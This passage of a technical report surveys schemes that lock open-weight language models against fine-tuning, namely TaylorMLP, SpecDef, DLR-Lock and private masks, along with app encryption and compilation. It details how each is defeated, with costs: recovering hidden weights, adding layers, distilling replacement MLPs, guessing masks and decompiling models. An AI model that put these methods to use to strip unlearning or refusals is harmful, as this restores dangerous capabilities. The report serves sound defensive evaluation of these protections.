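|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | The released model | By producing weights almost equal to the originals |
| Efficient inference | The released model and an input | By computing the same output with less work than the released model needs |
| Indistinguishability | Two original models trained on the same data, and the release of one of them | By naming the model behind the release |

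In the games for weight recovery and efficient inference, the adversary's advantage is simply the probability of winning. In the indistinguishability game, a coin toss wins half the time, so the formula subtracts luck:

advantage = 2 × |probability of winning − ½|

An adversary who is right 75 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

Security against weight recovery is the weakest of these properties. Anyone who can recover the original weights can also run them at full speed and compare them with two candidate models, so a scheme that lacks this property lacks the other two as well. The claim about speed assumes that recovering the weights takes little time compared with running the slow release, which is false for one short answer but soon becomes true with longer use.

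The indistinguishability game may be too strict for any model that people can run. A correct release gives nearly the same output as its original, and two separately trained models usually give somewhat different outputs. An adversary could therefore run all three models on the same input and see which original matches the release. The definition limits the adversary's computation, but the limit would have to rule out even a few runs to prevent this attack.

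None of the games measures how hard a release is to train. A scheme could hide its original weights perfectly and still let anyone attach an adapter. Another could make training harder but leave the original weights easy to recover. For this report, the definitions are most useful for testing schemes like TaylorMLP, whose resistance to training depends on keeping the original weights secret.

TaylorMLP failed the test. Yang and colleagues applied it to six models from Meta's OPT and Llama-2 families, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, and recovered between 99.76 and 100 percent of the hidden weights to within 1 percent of their true values. They could do this because each hidden weight is used to compute several published coefficients, which together determine it. Recovery took 20 seconds for the smallest model and less than ten minutes for the largest on a computer without a GPU. They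 estimated the cost at cloud prices to be $0.01 to $0.22 per model.

The recovered model runs at its original speed and trains like any other, so the locking factor is practically 1. Only people who use the release as intended are slowed down. Recovery took 319 seconds for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, and the TaylorMLP version of the similarly sized Mistral-7B took about 0.23 seconds longer per token than the original. By this rough comparison, an adversary would make up the time spent on recovery after generating roughly 1,400 tokens.

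Yang and colleagues recommend that future schemes start with a precise statement of what they protect against, base their proofs on well-studied mathematical assumptions, and be attacked by experts before release. The timing of those attacks matters most for open weights, because a developer can't move models that are already public to a better scheme after the first one is broken.

### How SpecDef slows training

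Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, returned to weight symmetry. Their method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), aims to make curvature so high that training becomes unstable at any useful learning rate. It doesn't hide the original weights.

By a standard result, gradient descent diverges at learning rates above 2/L, where L is the highest curvature of the error. In the ReLU example, rescaling raises the curvature for the first weight from 8 to 80,000, so the largest stable learning rate for that weight falls from 0.25 to 0.000025.

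The number of steps needed to guarantee a given result also rises with L. For ordinary gradient descent, it grows with the square of L, so a curvature 10,000 times higher means up to 100 million times as many steps. For the best possible method that uses only gradients, developed by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, it grows with the square root of L, so the same increase means 100 times as many steps.

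Below some learning rate, each update changes the weights too little to have a practical effect, much as a small update disappears when a trainer rounds it to four bits. Rosati and colleagues found that many language models learn nothing at rates below about 0.000001.

To raise curvature on purpose, a developer needs to know which property of the weights controls it. The answer involves singular values. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and the singular values are these factors. A matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, for example, stretches one direction threefold and leaves the other alone. Rosati and colleagues proved a lower bound on the highest curvature of a network:

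highest curvature ≥ largest singular value of a weight matrix × factors from the surrounding layers × alignment

Alignment is a number between 0 and 1. It is low when the surrounding layers hardly use the direction that the matrix stretches most, and the bound is then weak. In tests on a tiny three-layer network, raising one matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the highest curvature, averaged over 30 random starts, from about 1.5 to 580.

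SpecDef applies this by multiplying the largest singular values of a matrix by a number α and inserting an extra layer that divides the same directions by α. With α = 10,000, the diagonal entries of the matrix above become 30,000 and 1, and those of the extra layer are 0.0001 and 1. The matrix turns an input of (1, 1) into (30,000, 1), and the extra layer turns that into (3, 1), the same output as before.

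The extra layer is necessary because most current language models don't use ReLU. With SiLU, doubling the input does not double the output, since SiLU(2) is 1.76 and twice SiLU(1) is 1.46. A neighbouring layer on the other side of the activation function therefore can't make up for the change, but an extra layer directly next to the matrix can.

In most of their language-model experiments, Rosati and colleagues changed 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Changing several directions makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned with the surrounding layers. The operation is quick for the developer, taking less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b.

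### Tests on Llama and gpt-oss

Changing the weights had almost no effect on the finished model's abilities. At multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and one billion, scores on MMLU and three other common benchmarks changed by at most one point.

The main training tests used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the trainer started with a model that had undergone unlearning of dangerous biology and tried to restore that knowledge. In the other, the trainer used examples of harmful answers to make a model comply with harmful requests. The target score was 60 percent in both. Rosati and colleagues ran each combination three times and stopped a run when it reached the target or diverged, which they defined as the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text doubling. A diverged run counts as a success for the lock, because an adversary wants a working model.

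| Learning rate | Steps to restore knowledge, no lock | Multiplier that made all three runs diverge | Steps to harmful answers, no lock | Multiplier that made all three runs diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 120 | 2,500 | 293 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000005 | 33 | 1,000 | 96 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000008 | 26 | 1,000 | 76 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00001 | 26 | 1,000 | 63 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00003 | 33 | 1,000 | 40 | 7,500 |

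The multipliers are the smallest that worked among the six tested, which included none between 10,000 and a million. Training diverged at every learning rate once the multiplier was high enough, but the value needed differed by a factor of up to 1,000 between the two tasks. A developer who tested only one task could easily choose too low a value.

A lock that is too weak can help the adversary. At the lowest learning rate and a multiplier of 1,000, training on harmful answers took an average of 33 steps instead of 293, and the final score averaged 67 percent, although at least one run diverged. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients speed up training as long as the steps don't overshoot.

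The same happened with LoRA adapters trained on gpt-oss-20b at three learning rates. Without a lock, the model reached the target in 193 to 580 steps. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest rate, it took 16 steps on average and reached 67 percent, again with at least one diverged run. At 10,000, every run diverged at all three rates.

Rosati and colleagues also tested ten earlier methods for making unlearning permanent, and all of them failed once the learning rate was high enough. TAR, for example, lasted 510 steps at the lowest rate, so a test at that rate alone would have made it look successful. At the highest rate, the model regained the knowledge in 66 steps. Even a model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its original training data reached the target in 126 steps.

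SpecDef also withstood optimizers that estimate curvature or otherwise adapt to it. Training with Muon, the most effective of these, still diverged in every run at a multiplier of 100,000. In the image generator Stable Diffusion, adapter training restored nudity in 119 of 205 test images when the model had only undergone concept removal, and in none when SpecDef was also applied.

Rosati and colleagues did not test the modified model at very low learning rates. They chose the range by what works on an unmodified model, which had learned nothing at lower rates within 510 steps. A model with inflated gradients may respond differently, so the results don't rule out slow, stable training at a lower rate over many more steps.

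### The limit theorem

All these tests assume a trainer who uses the published model as it is. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef gives no security against anyone who understands it, because that person can multiply each altered matrix by the extra layer next to it and get the original matrix back. The inserted matrix A has the same weakness. SpecDef's locking factor is therefore practically 1 against an informed adversary.

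Rosati and colleagues proved that hiding the change better would not be enough. They showed that an adversary can reduce the largest singular value across the model's n weight matrices to its k-th root by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, which spread the stretching over several smaller factors. A value of one million falls to 1,000 with k = 2 and to 100 with k = 3. The model grows roughly k-fold, so the adversary's compute rises linearly with k.

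Under the theorem, the adversary has the advantage, because the defender has to increase the multiplier enormously to make the adversary add a few more layers. Rosati and colleagues checked this on Llama-3.1-8B with a single locked layer. Without a lock, the model regained the dangerous knowledge in 80 training steps.

| Layers the adversary adds | Multiplier 100,000 | Multiplier 1 million | Multiplier 1 billion |
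|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| 1 | 130 steps | Diverged | Diverged |
| 2 | 80 steps | 100 steps | Diverged |
| 3 | 30 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps |

The results fit the formula well. Training recovered whenever the root of the multiplier was about 316 or less, and diverged whenever it was 1,000 or more. When the multiplier rose from 100,000 to a billion, the adversary had to add three layers instead of one.

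Locking every layer makes the attack require more computation, because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply each other. In SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 in all layers required a model about four times larger, and undoing a multiplier of 10 million required one about ten times larger. With the larger multiplier, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a single GPU can still handle for a model of this size. The defense also has a drawback for the developer, since its extra layers more than doubled the size of the model that everyone must run, even before the attack.

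A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. Under common assumptions about the data and the activation functions, a developer can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, so any method that relies on unlimited curvature is vulnerable to the same countermeasure. The theorem doesn't cover methods that make each training step require more computation instead of requiring more or smaller steps.

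Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend SpecDef only where there is no determined adversary. They have in mind users who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while training it for a harmless purpose. SpecDef suits these users poorly because it also blocks harmless training, so they will probably choose another model or look for a way to remove the lock. A developer who wants people only to run a model does want to block all training, but also has to expect that some people will know how SpecDef works.

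SpecDef harms even honest users who never train the model. Rosati and colleagues report that quantization destroys a protected model, because a few bits can't cover such a wide range of values. In the example with 30,000 and 1 on the diagonal, four bits with even spacing give a step of about 4,286, so the 1 rounds to zero and the output changes from (3, 1) to (3, 0). Many people with home computers therefore can't use larger protected models, because their machines can run models of that size only in quantized form.

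## DLR-Lock and private masks: building in a higher training cost

The theorems behind SpecDef leave developers one option, which is to make each training step need more computation. Sakamoto and colleagues did this in May 2026 with DLR-Lock (deep low-rank residual locking). It keeps the model's output nearly the same but changes its structure so that running it forwards takes little computation and running it backwards takes a lot. Private Mask Pre-Training, a method from February 2026, instead hides which weights the developer trained.

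### Three kinds of lock

Sakamoto and colleagues sort other ways of locking a model into three groups. Symmetry-based locks use the reversible weight symmetries from the previous section.

Barrier-based locks insert a module that makes gradients explode or vanish in the backward pass. The developer has to produce this module by training, because an adversary could find a handmade one and remove it. But a module trained to imitate part of a finished model is usually smooth, with well-behaved gradients. A barrier strong enough to stop training also makes it harder for the developer to preserve the model's quality.

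To make a penalty-based lock, the developer optimizes the weights to raise some measure of training difficulty while keeping the model's performance. An early version of SpecDef, by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, works this way. Sakamoto and colleagues object that this method uses gradient descent to find weights from which gradient descent fails.

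One experiment tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The training rewarded either large changes to the weights or high curvature, and penalised any change in the output. No run came close to a strong lock with the output intact, across 29 strengths of the reward and three learning rates. Such weights exist, since rescaling the two layers by hand produces them. The experiment is only an illustration, because the network was tiny and neither reward directly measures how hard fine-tuning is.

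### The chain of thin layers

DLR-Lock replaces the MLP in every block of a language model and leaves the attention layers unchanged. In Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, 1,024 numbers represent each token. Two matrices in the original MLP each turn them into 3,072 numbers, and a third turns the combined result back into 1,024.

The replacement is a chain of 141 thin layers. Each one squeezes the 1,024 numbers down to 32, applies the SiLU activation function, expands the result back to 1,024 and adds it to what came in:

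next h = h + α × U × SiLU(V × norm(h))

V is the squeezing matrix, U the expanding one, and α a single trainable number. The norm step divides h by its typical size.

For example, suppose h is (1, 2, 0, −1) and the layer squeezes it to one number. The root mean square of h is 1.22, and dividing by it gives norm(h) = (0.82, 1.63, 0, −0.82). If V is (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.5), the squeezed value is 0.41, which SiLU turns into 0.245. With U = (1, 0, 2, 0) and α = 0.5, the layer adds 0.12 to the first number of h and 0.245 to the third, so the next h is (1.12, 2, 0.245, −1).

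A program that only runs the model can now overwrite the old h, but a trainer has to keep it, even with the whole chain frozen, because the slope of the norm step depends on that step's input. In the QLoRA example, by contrast, the backward pass through a frozen weight needed only the weight.

Sakamoto and colleagues count 3 × 1,024 + 2 × 32 = 3,136 stored numbers per token for each thin layer in full training. The table compares one original MLP with its replacement. The figure for the original's stored numbers comes from counting its intermediate results the same way.

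| For one token in one block | Original MLP | Chain of 141 thin layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9.4 million | 9.4 million |
| Multiplications in the forward pass | 9.4 million | 9.2 million |
| Numbers stored for the backward pass | about 14,300 | about 442,000 |

The file size and the arithmetic of inference stay the same, but activation memory grows about 31-fold. Across all 28 blocks, the chains' activations alone would take about 200 GB for a batch of 8,192 tokens at 16 bits.

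### The bound on the locking factor

Sakamoto and colleagues prove that the locking factor κ is at least on the order of d/r, where d is the number of values per token and r is the width to which each thin layer squeezes them. For Qwen3-0.6B, d/r is 1,024 / 32 = 32. They reason that if each token needs 32 times as much activation memory, a GPU can hold a batch only one thirty-second as large. If the GPU's speed is proportional to the batch size, training on the same data then takes 32 times as many GPU-hours.

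The proof assumes that the trainer stores every activation, that both models need the same number of tokens, and that MLP activations take up most of the memory. The assumption that training speed falls in proportion to batch size favors the lock, since a GPU that is already fully busy slows down by less than that when its batch shrinks.

A trainer can also avoid storing every activation by using gradient checkpointing, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover this. In their measurements, the locked Qwen3-0.6B did not fit on an 80 GB GPU at a batch of 8,192 tokens without checkpointing. With checkpointing inside each chain, it needed 31.8 GB, less than the 37.6 GB the unlocked model needed without checkpointing. A trainer who knows to use checkpointing therefore faces about 1.33 times the arithmetic instead of 32 times the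 memory.

### Building the lock by distillation

The developer makes the chains by training them to imitate the original MLPs. In the first phase, each chain trains separately for 500,000 steps to match its MLP's output on the same inputs. The chains can train in parallel, without a backward pass through the whole model.

Small errors in the 28 chains add up. After this phase, the locked model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 182, against 21.5 for the original. A second phase of 100,000 steps therefore trains all the chains together to match the original model's next-token probabilities, using only the 1,000 tokens that the original rates most likely. This lowered the perplexity to 23.4.

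In the second phase the backward pass runs through the locked model, so the developer faces the same penalty as an adversary, though only once. When Sakamoto and colleagues skipped the first phase, the results were worse at every compute budget. A developer therefore can't efficiently train a model in locked form from the beginning and has to lock a finished one.

### Quality and speed

The scores below are percentages of correct answers. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

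| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, locked | ARC-Easy, original | ARC-Easy, locked | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3 | 36.8 | 55.9 | 50.7 | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4 | 48.5 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 60.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 58.1 | 80.9 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 70.1 |

The drop in MMLU score grows with model size, from 3.5 points to 14.9. The locked 8B version scores only 2.7 points above the unlocked 1.7B version, which anyone can download and fine-tune. At 8B, the lock does not meet the condition that the model stay useful, unless the tolerance for lost performance is very wide.

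Sakamoto and colleagues blame the data they used in the second phase. They used the same 0.82 billion tokens at every model size, which is too little for a large model, and the tokens came from a different collection than Qwen's training data. To remove the mismatch, they pretrained three models on the same text they used for locking. Locking then changed accuracy by at most 2.9 points. But those models scored only about 25 percent on MMLU, which is what guessing gives, so the test could not show whether locking destroys knowledge. Tripling the second phase for Qwen3-0.6B brought its perplexity on Wikipedia text back to the original 21.5, but perplexity had already been close to the original, while MMLU accuracy had not.

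Even with equal arithmetic, the locked model can run slower than the original, because a GPU works efficiently on a few large multiplications and the chain consists of thousands of small ones that depend on each other. With ordinary software, the forward pass of the locked Qwen3-0.6B took 11.6 times as long as the original's at a batch of 8,192 tokens. Sakamoto and colleagues wrote and published special kernels that run many thin layers without sending the data back to main GPU memory. The table gives the time to read one text with these kernels, as a multiple of the original model's time.

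| Length of the text in tokens | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 5.16 | 5.91 |
| 1,024 | 2.69 | 3.46 |
| 4,096 | 1.49 | 1.97 |
| 32,768 | 1.07 | 1.21 |

The slowdown is smaller on long texts because most of the time goes to attention, which the lock doesn't change. Processing many texts at once also reduces it. With 32 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the slowdown factor for Qwen3-8B falls from 3.46 to 2.34.

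All of these figures are for reading a prompt. When writing an answer, a model processes only one new token at a time for each text, which gives the GPU very little work per thin layer. One person chatting with a locked model at home would probably see a much larger slowdown than the 1.21 figure.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

For the main test, Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the original and the locked Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text, using four learning rates with three repetitions. Each run took 5,000 steps and used 41 million tokens. The locked model started at nearly the same error as the original, but it improved more slowly and levelled off at a higher error. At the highest learning rate it diverged, while the original trained normally.

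Training the locked model to its best result took 4.8 times as many tokens as the original model needed to match it. The locked model also has to recompute its activations, which adds a third more arithmetic per token, so it needed 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as much arithmetic. With unoptimized software, it took 109 times as long. The timings of a single training step explain most of the gap between 6.4 and 109.

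| Milliseconds for 8,192 tokens | Original | Locked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, ordinary software | 60.1 | 694.4 | 11.6 |
| Full training step, ordinary software | 220.8 | 5,330.3 | 24.1 |
| Forward pass, optimized | 52.7 | 104.5 | 1.98 |
| Full training step, optimized | 189.8 | 997.6 | 5.26 |

A locked training step needs a third more arithmetic than an ordinary one but takes 24.1 times as long, because the GPU spends most of that time starting small operations and moving data. Multiplying 24.1 by 4.8 gives about 116, close to the measured 109. With the optimized step, the same calculation gives about 25.

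The training software can still improve, because the special kernels have no backward pass and the optimized training step therefore used only general-purpose compilation. Unsloth worked around a similar gap in gpt-oss within three days. Writing fast backward kernels for the chains is probably harder, but one person's work would help every later trainer. The 6.4 figure is a better guide to what would remain after such work, while the 109 figure applies to someone who uses today's tools as they are.

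Sakamoto and colleagues also report that direct fine-tuning never brought the locked model up to the original model's best result within the budget they tried. Locking had a larger effect on a model with 1.7 billion weights, where it increased the arithmetic needed for training by a factor of 13.3 and the time by a factor of 189.

Other tasks gave smaller factors. The table shows the models that they pretrained themselves. The token columns show how many times more tokens the locked model needed to reach the same result, and the time columns show the same ratio for GPU time with ordinary software. For the two instruction tasks, the time columns instead compare each model at its own best point, and the locked model's best was slightly worse.

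| Training task | Tokens, 0.6B | Tokens, 8B | Time, 0.6B | Time, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 2.5 | 2.4 | 62 | 40 |
| Following instructions | 5.2 | 1.5 | 47 | 17 |
| Giving harmful answers | 3.2 | 1.9 | 39 | 17 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 | 1.6 | 48 | 28 |
| Program code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 40 | 27 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 1.0 | 0.9 | 29 | 15 |

On the last task, both versions reached 90 percent accuracy after about the same number of steps. Sakamoto and colleagues expected this, since the model already separates positive from negative sentences internally and only has to learn how to report it. Removing refusals may be similar, because the model already has the information it declines to give. They tested how well the model predicted harmful answers, but left open whether its own replies became more harmful.

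It is unclear why locked models need extra training tokens. Sakamoto and colleagues locked their 1.7-billion-weight model in eight versions, with chains ranging from 142 layers to one. When fine-tuned, all eight levelled off at about the same error, well above the original's. Depth, the central idea of the method, therefore does not cause the slower learning. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between the new parts and the original design. Another possibility is that any module made by distillation copies the original's output but not how easily it learns. Depth does account for the activation memory and most of the extra time per step, but checkpointing and better software reduce these.

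### Recovering an unlocked model

Sakamoto and colleagues tried several ways around the lock. Training an adapter on the attention matrices with the chains frozen gave a best loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 2.64, compared with 2.50 for full fine-tuning of the locked model and 2.34 for the original. The adapter saved little memory because the frozen chains alone have about 70 GB of activations at that batch size. Every run without checkpointing failed on an 80 GB GPU. Holding the learning rate constant instead of lowering it during training did not close the gap either.

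The DLR-Lock experiments did not include training only the last few blocks, which would let the backward pass stop before it reached most of the chains. DLR-Lock also does not stop anyone from suppressing refusals by editing activations.

The most serious attack is to run the developer's procedure in reverse. The adversary copies the attention weights and embeddings from the release, replaces the chains with ordinary, randomly initialized MLPs, and trains the MLPs to imitate the locked model. The locked model only has to run forwards, so its activation memory and slow backward pass don't matter.

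Locking Qwen3-0.6B took 6.3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Of the recoveries that reached the best quality level, the most efficient took 7.5 × 10¹⁸, about 50 times as many as one fine-tuning run of the original model. That effort isn't worthwhile for a single task, but it can be for someone who adapts the model repeatedly or shares the result.

At the measured speeds, the 300,000 main steps of recovery would take roughly 25 hours on one H100, including the locked model's forward passes with Apple's published kernels. A 5,000-step fine-tuning run on the locked model takes 7.4 hours with ordinary software and 1.4 hours with optimized software. Recovery would therefore save time after about four such runs with ordinary software, or about twenty with optimized software.

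Sakamoto and colleagues name three remaining obstacles for the adversary. One is the compute needed for the recovery, which they estimate at about a fifth of the amount recommended for pretraining a model of this size. That recommendation implies about 20 training tokens per weight, but many developers now use far more. Microsoft's BitNet model was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, and the recovery would take well under 1 percent of the compute used in a run like that.

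Another obstacle for the adversary is that they usually don't have the text the developer used for locking. With four times the compute of the lowest-compute recovery, distillation on that text reached a perplexity of 15.20, compared with 15.70 on cleaned web text and 16.05 on raw web text. The difference is modest, and all three runs were still improving.

The last obstacle is that an adversary who trains an MLP to copy a chain can't tell from the error how close the copy is to the original MLP. In the second locking phase the chains adjust to each other's errors, so a single chain no longer behaves exactly like the MLP it replaced, and an ordinary MLP may be unable to copy it exactly. This matters little to someone who only wants a working model that trains normally.

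It is an open question whether the recovered model trains normally. Sakamoto and colleagues report its perplexity but no fine-tuning results. If distillation itself causes the slower learning, the recovered model could also learn slowly, though each step would not take extra time.

For a public release, the main weakness of DLR-Lock is that recovery takes about as much work as locking, whereas breaking encryption takes vastly more work than applying it. The developer would need a better method to make recovery much harder. A popular model would attract volunteers, as the leaked miqu did, and once one of them shared a recovered version, anyone could train it. DLR-Lock makes more sense for a model that few people want to adapt, or against users who won't look beyond standard tools. These judgments rest on one group's results with models of up to 8 billion weights, which no independent group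 appears to have replicated yet.

### Private Mask Pre-Training

Unlike DLR-Lock, Private Mask Pre-Training has a secret that an authorised user could use to unlock the model. It builds on the finding that a large network often contains a smaller subnetwork that could do nearly the same job alone.

The developer begins pretraining normally and, after a short warm-up, picks such a subnetwork, containing for example 70 percent of the weights. A mask, which is a list with one bit per weight, records the choice. Training then updates only the chosen weights. At the end, the developer publishes all the weights in one ordinary file and keeps the mask private.

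Anyone who fine-tunes the file in the usual way changes both kinds of weights. The method's developers claim that this harms the model because its error is flat in the directions that pretraining explored and steep in the others. Their plots fit the claim. Moving the weights a little in a random direction within the subnetwork barely changed the error, while moving all of them increased it sharply. SpecDef also relies on curvature, but raises it by other means.

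The experiments used models of the TinyLlama design and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Without the mask, fine-tuning gained little at every subnetwork size from 50 to 90 percent of the weights. Neither three different learning rates nor longer training restored the gains. Fine-tuning with the mask, which changes only the subnetwork, did as well or better on all tasks. A randomly chosen mask gave weaker protection.

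The evidence is thin. Pretraining ran for 20,000 updates on a single GPU, which is very little by current standards. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the models with and without a mask both scored close to the 50 percent expected by chance on tests with two possible answers. Similar scores near chance don't show that the mask preserved the model's abilities. The results are also test scores after a fixed amount of training, not the GPU-hours needed to reach a fixed score, so they can't be used to calculate a locking factor.

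The method's developers also considered an adversary who tries to find the mask from gradients. They argue that the gradients of chosen and frozen weights overlap too much to tell the two groups apart. But they assume the adversary doesn't know what share of the weights the mask covers or what each group's gradients typically look like. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an adversary knows the method, and could pretrain a small masked model to learn what each group's gradients typically look like. The developers' own analysis shows that gradients close to zero mostly belong to frozen weights, which is already a clue to the mask. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the size of the weights and the curvature could also reveal it.

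A partly correct guess might be enough, because every frozen weight the adversary leaves alone removes one steep direction. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate the guess has to be. The adversary could also try to avoid the steep directions without knowing the mask, for instance by estimating the curvature for each weight and taking smaller steps where it is high.

Even a mask that nobody can guess could leak, as the miqu files did. Every authorised user needs a copy, and the mask for a model with a billion weights takes up only 125 MB.

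### What legitimate users lose

Both methods hinder harmless training as well as harmful training. Sakamoto and colleagues see this as a strength because the developer doesn't have to predict which data an adversary will use, but they acknowledge that harmless adaptation becomes impossible too. People who adapt models to minority languages would need the same extra computing resources as someone who wants to remove refusals, and they are probably less willing to spend them.

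DLR-Lock also affects people who never train the model. They get a somewhat weaker version that runs slowly without special kernels. Researchers can still read the activations between blocks, but inside each block they would find 141 thin layers instead of the MLP that the developer trained.

With Private Mask Pre-Training, the developer decides who may adapt the model by choosing who gets the mask. A developer who uses DLR-Lock could do something similar by giving selected users the original weights or by fine-tuning the model on request. In both cases, someone who wants to adapt the published model has to ask the developer first, much like a customer of a hosted model.

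## Compiled and encrypted models on phones and in browsers

DLR-Lock and private masks leave the user with a readable weight file. A model in a phone app or browser often comes as part of a program instead, and the developer may have encrypted or compiled it to protect their investment or make it run faster. Doing so also removes things that training needs.

### What compilation removes

*DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of putting a model into a program. In the simpler one, the developer ships a file containing the model's structure and weights, along with a general library that reads the file and carries out each operation. Someone who wants to train the model can use this file much like an ordinary open-weight release. In the other, the developer compiles the model ahead of time, translating it into machine code for one type of processor. The result is a self-contained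 program with a function that takes an input and returns an output.

A compiler simplifies the model's list of operations. It calculates in advance whatever doesn't depend on the input, which programmers call constant folding. For example, the four weights used earlier, when rounded to four bits, were the whole numbers 4, −2, 1 and −7 with a step of 0.14. A compiler can multiply each number by the step once and store 0.56, −0.28, 0.14 and −0.98, so the step no longer appears in the program.

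The compiler also merges neighbouring operations (operator fusion). If a ReLU follows the layer, the compiler can produce a single function for both. With the inputs 1, 2, 0 and −1, this function adds up the four products to get 0.98 and writes the larger of 0.98 and zero to memory. With a smooth activation function such as SiLU, a backward pass would also need the sum from before the activation, which a fused function doesn't have to write to memory.

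General software can multiply matrices of any size, but compiled code is specific to the sizes in the model. Wu and colleagues note that two layers of the same type compile to different functions if their dimensions differ. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows a compiled function that checks each dimension of its input against a fixed number. The first dimension is 1, so the function takes one image at a time, whereas training normally uses batches. The function also receives 112 channels of data as 28 groups of four, which suits the processor's instructions but differs from the original model's layout.

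Finally, the compiler translates only the forward pass, and the machine code has no readable list of operations from which training software could derive the backward pass. Users of gpt-oss faced a smaller version of this problem with OpenAI's MXFP4 kernels, as do users of the forward-only kernels that Apple's researchers wrote for DLR-Lock. In both cases the model's structure and weights were readable, so a programmer could write the missing backward pass.

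Compiling a model preserves its weights and the formulas it computes. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) observed in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* that compilers produce very different machine code for the same operation, but that every version computes the same formula. Someone who recognises the formula can therefore work out which operation the code performs.

### Encrypted models in phone apps

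Encryption protects a model while it is in storage or on its way to the phone. The app must decrypt the model before running it, and the weights are then unencrypted in the phone's memory.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how many app developers encrypted their models and how much protection this gave. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained models. They counted a model file as encrypted if its bytes looked almost perfectly random.

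| App store | Apps collected | Apps with models | Share of these that encrypted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |

Of the apps with models, 602 (41 percent) did not encrypt them. Anyone could get these models by downloading the app and unpacking it.

Sun and colleagues then tried to recover the decrypted models from 82 apps, using a deliberately simple tool. The tool works only if the app runs its model, which they got 29 apps to do. Some of the others were loan or banking apps that required a local bank account. They recovered the models from 18 of the 29, or 62 percent (their paper gives 66). Many developers buy their models from the same few suppliers, so the same protected models appeared in 347 apps.

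Sun and colleagues picked the Chinese apps by popularity and variety, so the 62 percent isn't an estimate for encrypted apps in general. They consider their result a lower bound on how serious the problem was, since a more skilled attacker would have recovered more. Extra layers of encryption didn't prevent recovery in the cases they describe. One loan app encrypted its models individually, packed them together and encrypted the package again, but the researchers still recovered them.

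They contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. Two of these had no practical way to protect their models, and one of the two was waiting for hardware support.

These models were very different from today's language models. The largest was 20 MB, and most of them recognised faces or read identity cards. Theft was the main concern, because companies paid $50,000 to $200,000 a year to license a supplier's face recognition for offline use. But the result also applies to training, because a decrypted model file contains the same structure and weights as an unencrypted one. Encryption alone therefore gives a locking factor close to 1 once someone recovers and shares the model.

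### Recovering a network from compiled code

Recovering a model from compiled code takes more work, since even a plain copy of the program doesn't show the model's structure. General decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like source code, produce long loops of arithmetic that are hard to interpret. In 2022, two teams presented decompilers designed for neural networks.

Wu and colleagues compiled three image-recognition networks with two compilers for up to three types of processor, which gave 15 programs. The largest network had 3.4 million weights. Their decompiler, DnD, reconstructed all 15 with the correct structure. On 10,000 test images per network, the reconstructed versions gave the same answers as the originals.

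Wu and colleagues also recovered a network from a commercial microcontroller board and used it to make images that mislead the original. These images reduced the original's accuracy from 88.4 to 11.4 percent, while an attack without the recovered network only reduced it to 57.3 percent. The stronger attack follows the gradient, so it is the most direct evidence in either study that a recovered network has a working backward pass, although they didn't use it to train the network further.

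Liu and colleagues covered only the x86 processors common in PCs and servers, but tested larger networks. Their decompiler, BTD, processed 65 programs in 60 hours on a single workstation. The largest network had 138 million weights, which BTD recovered with an error rate below 0.1 percent for one compiler and zero for another. When recompiled, almost all the recovered networks behaved exactly like the originals. The main exception was a version of ResNet18, where BTD got the order of about 73,000 weights in one layer wrong.

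More recent work casts some doubt on BTD's accuracy. BTD recognises operations with a model trained on examples of compiled code. Li and colleagues found that 57.9 percent of the training examples for one compiler, and 18.3 percent for another, also appeared in the test data. After they removed the overlap, BTD made many more mistakes, especially with compiler versions absent from its training data.

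Li and colleagues' own decompiler, NeuroDeX, uses a large language model to recognise the operations, so it doesn't need training examples from the same compiler. They tested it on 96 programs made from 12 networks. After some errors were corrected, it recovered the 88 programs with ordinary weights almost exactly. The other eight contained quantized networks, which earlier decompilers could not handle, and NeuroDeX produced only approximate copies of these. On average, the copies' top answer was right 72 percent of the time, and the right answer was among their top five 86 percent of the time.

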